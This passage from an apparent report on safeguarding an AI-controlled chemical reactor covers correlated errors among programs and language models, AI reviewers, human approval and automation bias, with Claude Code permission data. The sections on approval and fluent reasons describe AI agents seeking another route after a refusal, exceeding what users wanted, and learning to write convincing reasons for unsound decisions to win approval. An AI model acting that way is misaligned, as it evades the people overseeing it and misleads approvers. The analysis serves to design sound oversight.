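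Design gaps have no such ceiling, because the misses they cause increase with the number of times the safeguard is needed. If 1% of the AI's dangerous errors create a hot spot too far from the sensor for the trip to detect, 100 dangerous errors a year will cause one miss a year on average, and no test of the hardware will reveal why. An AI that often needs stopping will run into such gaps sooner than one that rarely does. The plant should therefore count every time a safeguard acts, even when no harm results, and remove the AI from control if the count exceeds what the analysis assumed.

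### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using the 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote the programs from one specification for an anti-missile system that had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

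In a million further tests, six programs never failed and the worst failed on fewer than 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and they limited their finding to this one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment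 anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The model, the software around it and the programming language varied, and 48 of 69 programs passed the entry test. Of a million tests, 429 made at least two of these programs fail, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs had the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them.

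Voting among three programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can outvote. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419, because two programs with the same misunderstanding outvote a correct one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

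### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

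Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the highest possible. They also measured how similarly two models write by using a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in their answers to unrelated prompts. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged about 0.17, and the least alike about 0.09. The agreement beyond chance is smaller than the raw 60% suggests, but it remains, and choosing models that write differently might reduce it.

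Shared errors can make a vote worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. The three models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

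Some evidence suggests that different models often make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined three leading models that judged whether an AI's work met written requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Even that overlap may be greater than chance would produce. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, it would be about 5% for two independent judges that each err on 10% of items, though about 18% if each erred on 30%. The overlap evidently depends on the task, and none of these tasks involved operating a plant.

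### Using one AI to check another

Suppose the plant adds a language model to review the reactor AI's proposals, and in a general test the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous ones. The plant needs to know what share it misses of the dangerous proposals the reactor AI actually makes. If both models misjudge cold, unreactive feedstock in the same way, the reviewer might miss 40% of them. The safeguards behind it would then face a demand 0.4 times a year, four times as often as the general test suggested.

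A model is an especially poor check on itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, models accepted wrong answers more readily when the answers were their own, even in a fresh conversation that hid who had written each answer.

A second review by a different model can catch more errors than a second review by the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and scripts that one model had generated. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model alone, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Some records of the same-model reviews also cannot be verified. Even the mixed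 pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

An AI reviewer is worth having if it reduces the number of dangerous commands, but it should not count as an independent layer with its own factor of 0.1 or 0.01. Engineers can measure how often a dangerous proposal gets past the AI and its reviewer together, and use that as the demand frequency. A pressure switch with no connection to either model is a much better candidate for the next layer, because it doesn't use the feedstock data that the models could misread.

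### Google's data-centre cooling system

One of the best-known layered designs around a learned controller is in Google's data centres. From 2016 an AI recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and people carried them out. In 2018 the company let it act directly. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. DeepMind's announcement, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), lists eight safeguards:

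- continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety limits;
- an automatic switch to a neutral state after a breach;
- a smooth handover, so that the switch causes no sudden changes;
- two checks of every action, one in the cloud and one in the building's own control system;
- constant communication between the cloud and the building;
- estimates of uncertainty, so that the system discards actions in which it has little confidence;
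- fixed rules that take over if the AI fails;
- an operator override at any time.

DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% after the first months, although the operators had confined the AI to a narrow range.

Under the rules of layer of protection analysis, these eight safeguards count as far fewer than eight layers. The smooth handover and the communication link only support other safeguards. The uncertainty estimate comes from the AI's own models and may be low even when they are wrong. The two checks are more valuable because the building's control system applies its own limits, but a false temperature reading could make both fail. A server hall usually warms over minutes, which gives operators time to respond, so they deserve more credit here than at the reactor. Servers also normally shut themselves down if they overheat. DeepMind's announcement does not include the number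 of times each safeguard acted, which an analyst would need to estimate the benefit.

The method has spread to other buildings. Jim Gao, one of the engineers behind it, co-founded Phaidra in 2019 to sell similar control systems to industry. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes trials that a team from DeepMind and Google ran with the equipment maker Trane at two commercial sites, cutting energy use by about 9% and 13%. These sites had fewer sensors and less data than Google's own, and the researchers said that staying within the operating limits was one of the main difficulties.

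### When another layer adds risk

In autumn 2026 David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, urged AI laboratories to copy the redundant safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. But the sociologist Charles Perrow, drawing on nuclear power, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unplanned ways and there is little time to intervene. Safety devices are parts too, so adding them can make such a system harder to understand.

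One of Perrow's cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a zirconium plate came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. The designers had added the plate late in the project as a precaution against the effects of a meltdown.

An extra safety layer can lose money and add danger through needless shutdowns, even if it never breaks anything itself. Suppose the reactor gets a fourth independent layer that also fails once in 100 demands and causes one needless shutdown every five years. At $200,000 per shutdown, lost production averages $40,000 a year. With three layers, a $100 million explosion was expected once in a million years, so the fourth layer saves about $99 a year in expected losses. Restarts also carry some danger. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bursting the vessel, the extra restarts add a risk of 2 in a million a year, twice the explosion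 risk that remained with three layers.

Better design can avoid some of this. With three temperature sensors and a trip that acts when any two read high, one faulty sensor can't stop the plant or disable the trip. Complacency is harder to prevent by design. If managers see the new layer as a reason to run the AI nearer its limits, and its dangerous errors rise from one a year to ten, that cancels out a tenfold reduction in risk. Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth layer, but it gives little reason to remove the first, because an unprotected reactor with this AI would burst about once a year.

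### Accidents without a broken part

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, criticises the model behind such calculations, which treats an accident as a chain of events, one failure after another. Safeguards can weaken together under the same commercial pressure, and parts that all work as specified can still cause an accident through the way they interact.

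Her example of decay is the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare to burn it and water jets to contain it. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have made a disaster look almost impossible. But the plant was losing money, and when the gas leaked, the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service, the scrubber could not cope and the jets did not reach high enough.

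The reactor could also have an accident without any safety device failing. Suppose the AI stays within its limits but runs the vessel so cold that unreacted material builds up, then reacts and heats the vessel twice as fast as the engineers assumed. The external controller and the trip would both act as specified, but too late. The relief valve may be too small for the same reason. An analysis that multiplied the three devices' failure probabilities would miss this accident.

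Leveson proposes analysing safety as a problem of control. Engineers ask which commands would be unsafe in which conditions, and what could lead a controller, a manager or a regulator to give them. This method is better than layer of protection analysis at finding hazards such as a cold reactor full of unreacted material, but it doesn't estimate how often accidents would happen, so owners can't use it to decide whether a second sensor is worth more than a fourth layer. Plants can use Leveson's method to find dangerous situations and layer of protection analysis to compare remedies.

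They should then use the result to compare designs, not to forecast the actual risk. Even a 1% chance that the analysts overlooked something that bursts the vessel once in 1,000 years adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the risk calculated for the three layers.

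## Human authorisation and the conditions under which it works

The operator did not count as a protection layer in the reactor calculation, because a reactor heating at the maximum rate leaves a person too little time to respond. A restart after a trip can wait for hours, so requiring a person's approval could prevent an accident. Whether it does depends on what the approver knows, how many other requests they receive that day, and what happens after a refusal.

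### Authorising, vetoing, monitoring and taking the blame

If an AI proposes to restart a reactor and nobody answers, the reactor stays off when the restart requires human authorisation, but the restart goes ahead when humans only have a right of veto. An operator who monitors the restart watches it on a screen and can step in if something looks wrong. An operator who signs the restart form may be blamed for an explosion without having had any real chance to prevent it.

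A plant can drift from one of these arrangements to another without changing its rules. For example, its rules may still require an operator's signature after operators have begun approving every request without reading it.

Software developers have made a similar change deliberately. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, and can ask for permission before it acts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly replaced authorisation with monitoring. This often makes sense for code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version, but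 less so for a reactor restart, where the operator may notice the problem only after the vessel has started to overheat.

### Five conditions for useful approval

An approver needs enough time, information that does not come only from the AI, the competence to judge it, the power to refuse, and few enough requests to consider each one properly.

Human approval is too slow to protect a reactor that is already overheating. At 0.4 °C a second, the temperature climbs from 165 °C to 180 °C in 37.5 seconds. Emergency cooling needs 30 of those seconds to work, so an operator asked to approve it would have 7.5 seconds to read the request, check the instruments and answer. The external controller should therefore start the cooling without waiting for approval.

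Approval can still govern restarts and requests to disable an interlock, which have no such deadline. A proposed feed increase can normally wait too.

**Independent information** matters because an approver who sees only the AI's summary will probably repeat the AI's mistakes. If a faulty sensor gives the AI a falsely low reactor temperature, the AI's request will show the same temperature, perhaps with an explanation that makes the request more persuasive without adding evidence. The approver needs a reading from another sensor or a report from someone who has inspected the equipment.

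The request should also state what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. Typically it showed a command but not its effect on their files, and even a short command can run a long program the user has never read. Similarly, an operator cannot properly judge the request "Open valve 12 to 60%" without knowing how hot the reactor will become.

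Some effects become visible only over several requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link each request to earlier actions and show their combined consequences. If the reactor's AI asks for a 5% increase in the feed rate four times in an afternoon, each request looks modest, but together they raise the rate by about 22%. The screen should show the total change since a person last reviewed the feed rate.

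**Competence** depends on the question being asked as well as the person answering it. An operator cannot recalculate a forecast that an AI made from thousands of readings, but can judge whether an inspector has found the cause of a trip.

**Power to refuse** means the operator can say no without being punished for lost production, and the refusal prevents the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that AI agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. If the operator refuses more feed, the reactor's AI might reduce the coolant instead, which also heats the vessel. Limits on the reactor's temperature and heating rate would cover both routes, so the external controller should enforce them.

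### Too many requests

Suppose an operator has to approve 200 proposals in an eight-hour shift, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the operator catches 70% of the dangerous ones. The expected number of missed proposals per shift is

200 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.06

or one about every 17 shifts. With three shifts a day, a dangerous proposal gets through in less than six days. Each one then depends on the external controller and the other protection layers.

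The operator has 2.4 minutes for each proposal and no time for anything else. If the operator wrongly refuses 2% of the sound proposals, there will be about four needless refusals a shift, or nearly 29 for every correct one. Colleagues will then reasonably expect the next refusal to be a mistake, and may press the operator to approve more.

The obvious improvement is to let the AI make routine changes within fixed limits and send the operator only the unusual ones. Suppose ten proposals a shift now need approval, including all the dangerous ones, and the operator catches 95% of the dangerous ones because there is more time to examine each proposal. One dangerous proposal then gets through every 100 shifts on average.

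But if the limits are set so that a quarter of the dangerous proposals fall within them, nobody reviews those proposals, and the total returns to about one every 17 shifts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a related problem in software, where a permission that a user sets in advance may not suit the situation in which the agent later uses it.

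### Automation bias

A catch rate of 70% may be optimistic. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. Complacency means checking an automatic system too little, and it appears mainly when people are doing other tasks at the same time. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system did not report, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners.

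In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied, presumably because they had learned to keep checking. They also did much better when watching the gauges was their only task. An operator who handles alarms and phone calls while supervising an AI that has worked well for months is in much the same position as the volunteers who did worst.

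Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

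People may not become more sceptical of machines in a physical emergency. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* cites a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire in which every participant followed a guide robot instead of leaving by a clearly marked exit, although some had already seen the robot malfunction. They may have assumed that an emergency robot had information they lacked. This assumption is hard to train away because it is often sensible.

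Rare errors are also easy to miss even without an AI's advice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. At the reactor, only one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. Operators have more training than these volunteers and more at stake, but they too will spend nearly all their time approving safe proposals.

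### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

The largest measurements of approval in practice come from programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because if 99.9% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

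A better test is whether people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

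If the reactor's operator caught only 13.6% of dangerous proposals, one would get through about every six shifts. An operator would probably catch more, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. But the fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to worry about long shifts. Tiredness may not explain all of it, because testers who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the start.

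Anthropic compared the testers with an AI classifier that reviews commands automatically, which it has now made the default for many users. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The difference is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because users who are interrupted less can hand over more work.

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of these, or about 5%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous, so a human approver placed behind an AI reviewer may catch fewer dangerous commands than their general catch rate suggests.

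Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap may overstate the difference in attention, since people can disagree with plans for reasons unrelated to safety. It is still consistent with people thinking harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. The company reports that including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Initially hiding the AI's account from a human approver may help for the same reason. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone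 further than its user wanted.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

An approver and an AI form a team, so experiments on human-AI teams are relevant to authorisation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two average scores in standard deviations), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

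In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as an approver does. The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

| Task in one of the experiments | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. Across the experiments, combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 where people were better alone and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better alone. This is a problem for human approval, because a plant would normally delegate a decision when the AI makes it better than the operators do.

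The analysis calls for some caution. It found no clear overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. Most of the AI systems were also older than today's language models.

An October 2026 update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*) covers generative AI, which produces text or images. It analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. But the two analyses reached similar results from almost entirely different studies.

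However, average performance is the wrong measure for a safety approver. The operator who catches 70% of dangerous proposals and wrongly refuses 2% of sound ones is correct about 98% of the time, while approving everything would be correct 99.9% of the time. In an experiment that scored accuracy, adding this operator would have made the AI's results worse. Yet the operator prevents 70% of the dangerous actions, and most of the extra errors only reduce production somewhat. The meta-analyses are therefore good evidence against adding a person to improve routine decisions, but they don't show whether a person can prevent rare disasters.

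In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The association may have other causes, but it suggests a way to divide the work at the reactor, where the AI could prepare the restart settings while a person establishes why the reactor tripped.

### The Patriot shootdowns and Petrov's decision

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the returning aircraft as a missile attacking the battery. A British investigation found that the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal had apparently failed, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the operators had little other information to check the classification against.

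In April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that a commander responded to what looked like a missile by ordering the launchers to be ready, without intending to fire. By his account, the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, although the commander had not authorised the shot.

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and he doubted the new satellite system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

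| Condition | Patriot crew and the Tornado | Petrov |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute | Several minutes |
| Independent information | Little | His own knowledge of how an attack would probably look |
| Competence | Training that gave little practice in spotting false alarms | An engineer's knowledge of the warning system |
| Power to refuse | Yes, but the battery might have been hit | Yes, but he risked punishment |

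The contrast between Petrov and the Patriot crew fits the conditions for useful approval, but two cases cannot establish how often people correct a machine. Petrov became famous because he was right, and he later said he had thought the chances that the alarm was real were about even. We do not know how many other officers would have made the same judgement, or how often Patriot crews stopped a mistaken engagement. A crew that hesitated more might have spared the Tornado but been killed by a real missile on another day.

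Petrov did not control the Soviet missiles either. His superiors would have had to decide what to do with his report, and ground radar could later have contradicted the satellites. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war, but someone else might have recognised the mistake if he had not. Both warning systems used conventional software, so the cases are better evidence about people under pressure than about modern AI.

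### Lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a lasting problem with human supervision. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who seldom runs the process by hand loses the skill to do so, and the occasions that require it are likely to be the hardest. Bainbridge also noted that people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

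Her argument also applies to approval. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than an operator can in the time available, the operator cannot check in that time whether it weighed them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This objection is strong when operators are asked to approve an AI's calculations, but weaker when they are asked whether a pipe is clear.

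Some recent evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% a few months afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

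*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that supervising an agent wears down the attention and critical thinking that good supervision needs. It also describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. It is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from writing and programming, and nobody has measured how fast plant operators lose skill when they work with AI. Still, it is plausible that they do lose skill, which is reason enough for a plant to test its own staff.

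### Oversight on paper, and misplaced blame

Ben Green's 2022 review of oversight policies identified three common approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All three rely on people to catch the algorithm's errors, so Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works. He also wants them to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to let the public review both arguments.

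Much of Green's evidence comes from public decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where officials may never learn whether they were right. The owners of a chemical plant can run the same scenario in a simulator many times and see whether the vessel overheats. Green's demand for evidence is therefore easier for them to meet, and they have less excuse for not meeting it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automatic system can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A car's crumple zone, by contrast, absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

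After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the car's safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, although the company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge" for design failures and argues that people left to watch a mostly reliable machine will look for stimulation. But the driver was streaming a television programme, which was more than an unavoidable lapse of attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It is reasonable to hold both responsible, and Elish's argument is a reason not to blame the driver alone.

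Htin proposes treating a company as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI without designing the job around what people can do. The reactor's owners could record how long each approval took, what information the operator had and how many other requests were waiting. After an accident, investigators could use these records to tell whether the operator was careless or could not have assessed the request properly.

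### Ways to make approval more reliable

**Two-person approval** is most effective when the operators' errors are independent. If each operator catches 70% of dangerous proposals and their errors are independent, both miss only 9%, and one dangerous proposal gets through about every 56 shifts, compared with every 17 with a single operator. But the second operator may relax because the first has already approved, or both may read the same misleading screen. If the second catches only 20% of what the first lets through, one gets through about every 21 shifts.

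Parasuraman and Manzey report in their review that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The two operators should therefore decide without knowing each other's answer, and use different evidence. Before a restart, for example, one could examine the temperature records while the other inspects the coolant pipe.

**Judging before seeing the AI's proposal** keeps people from using it as their starting point. Htin gives the example of a judge who must record reasons before seeing an algorithm's risk score and then reconcile any difference. At the reactor, the operator could look at the instruments, write down a safe feed rate and only then see what the AI proposes. A large gap between the two rates would be a reason to investigate.

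In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking them to give their own answer first. These methods reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. An operator would also find it exhausting to go through such a step 200 times a shift, so it is better suited to restarts and interlock bypasses.

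**Planted test cases** let a plant test how well its approvers spot dangerous requests during normal work. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage. If the reactor's software added two dangerous proposals to each shift's 200, about one request in 92 would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. Wolfe's results suggest that this would make the real ones easier to notice.

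The tests also show how the catch rate changes late in a shift or when many alarms are active. However, the operator may learn to recognise the artificial cases and still miss the real ones, so engineers need to vary the test cases and include near misses from the plant's own records. They must also ensure that an approved test proposal can never reach the valve. In Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command could run.

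**Practice without the AI** is the most direct answer to Bainbridge. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. Reactor operators could start in a simulator, where they can safely practise handling faults such as a blocked pipe or a misleading sensor. Later they could run the real reactor by hand on a quiet shift, with all automatic protection still active.

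These exercises reduce production, and some may be riskier than leaving the AI in control. But they are the only way to find out how long the plant's present staff need to bring the reactor under steady manual control. If that takes two hours, an emergency plan that allows ten minutes needs to change.

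## Whether a fluent justification is evidence that a decision is sound

Even operators with enough time and skill have to decide how much weight to give an AI's stated reasons for a request. The reactor's AI, for example, gives a clear and confident explanation that cites cold coolant, unreactive feedstock and spare capacity. Whether this explanation should make an operator more willing to approve the request depends on how often the AI would write an equally clear one for a bad decision.

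### Fluent, plausible, faithful and correct

A justification is fluent if it reads smoothly and its parts fit together. It is plausible if a particular reader believes it, so an explanation may be plausible to a trainee but not to an experienced chemist. It is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and correct if what it says about the world is true. The decision itself is sound if it is acceptably safe and fit for its purpose.

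*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), gives an example of text that is fluent and wrong. It shows Google's AI overview for a search about safety cases for PES, which in this field normally means programmable electronic systems. The overview gave sensible-looking steps for building a safety case, but it treated PES as personal protective equipment and ended with advice on masks and gloves.

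Faithfulness and correctness are harder to judge from the text. Each of these four justifications could be equally fluent and plausible:

| What happens at the reactor | Faithful? | Stated facts correct? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cuts the feed because the pressure is rising, and gives that reason. The pressure is rising. | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| The AI raises the feed because a sensor reads 140 °C, and gives that reason. The sensor is stuck and the vessel is at 160 °C. | Yes | No | Unsound |
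| The AI cuts the feed because its training data linked this hour of the day with low feed, but it cites a vibrating coolant pump. The pump really is failing. | No | Yes | Sound |
| The AI raises the feed because the coolant is cold and the feedstock unreactive, and gives those reasons. Both are true, but unreacted material is building up. | Yes | Yes | Unsound |

A decision can therefore be dangerous even if the AI explains it honestly, or good even if the explanation is invented. A faithful explanation still helps predict what the AI will do next. An operator who believes the story about the vibrating pump will expect the AI to cut the feed whenever a pump vibrates, but it may not do so at a different hour.

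### The likelihood ratio of fluent reasons

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It shows how far the evidence should change someone's confidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if sound) / P(evidence if unsound)

Suppose an operator is 95% confident, based on the AI's record, that a feed decision is sound, meaning neither dangerous nor wasteful. The odds that it is sound are then 19 to 1. Suppose also that the AI gives fluent reasons for 99% of its sound decisions and 95% of its unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so fluent reasons raise the odds to 19.8 to 1 and the operator's confidence to 95.2%.

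| Evidence | If sound | If unsound | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent reasons | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 95.2% |
| Missing or incoherent reasons | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 79% |
| Passing an independent check | 99% | 5% | 19.8 | 99.7% |
| Failing an independent check | 1% | 95% | 0.01 | 17% |

Among 10,000 such decisions, 500 are unsound. An operator who approved every decision that came with fluent reasons would approve 475 of the unsound ones, while an operator who relied on the independent check would approve 25. The check has this effect only if it does not repeat the AI's errors. If it uses the same faulty sensor as the AI and therefore passes half of the unsound decisions, confidence that an approved decision is sound rises only to 97.4%.

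A missing or incoherent explanation changes the operator's confidence far more than a fluent one does, so it is a good reason to stop and investigate. But just 120 of the 10,000 decisions lack a coherent explanation, and refusing all 120 would stop only 25 of the 500 unsound decisions.

The argument depends heavily on the invented figure that the AI can write fluent reasons for 95% of unsound decisions. If the figure were only 10%, fluency would raise the operator's confidence to 99.5%. A plant could estimate the real figure by having the AI justify decisions that its engineers know to be unsound and counting how many explanations convince operators.

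Clear writing was probably better evidence of a sound decision when people had to produce it themselves. An engineer who doesn't understand a reactor will find it hard to write 20 coherent pages about it, and trying may expose the gaps in their understanding. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, argues that engineers can come to understand a system through this struggle. A language model can write the 20 pages in a minute, whether or not anyone at the plant understands the reactor.

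### How training for approval weakens the evidence

Developers often train language models by rewarding the answers people prefer. If a plant's AI were rewarded whenever an operator approved one of its requests, it could get more reward by making better decisions or by writing more convincing reasons for poor ones. Operators who couldn't tell the difference would reward both equally.

The effect is easiest to calculate if the AI drafts several explanations and shows the operator only the most convincing. Suppose a single draft is convincing for 90% of sound decisions and 40% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, and a convincing explanation raises confidence from 95% to 97.7%. With five independent drafts, the chance that at least one is convincing is

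- for a sound decision, 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%;
- for an unsound decision, 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92.2%.

The ratio falls to 1.08, and a convincing explanation now raises confidence only to 95.4%, although the AI's decisions are as good as before. Training on approval can have the same effect more gradually, by making the kind of draft that wins approval more common. The ratio could even fall below one if the AI learned to argue hardest for the decisions that the facts least supported.

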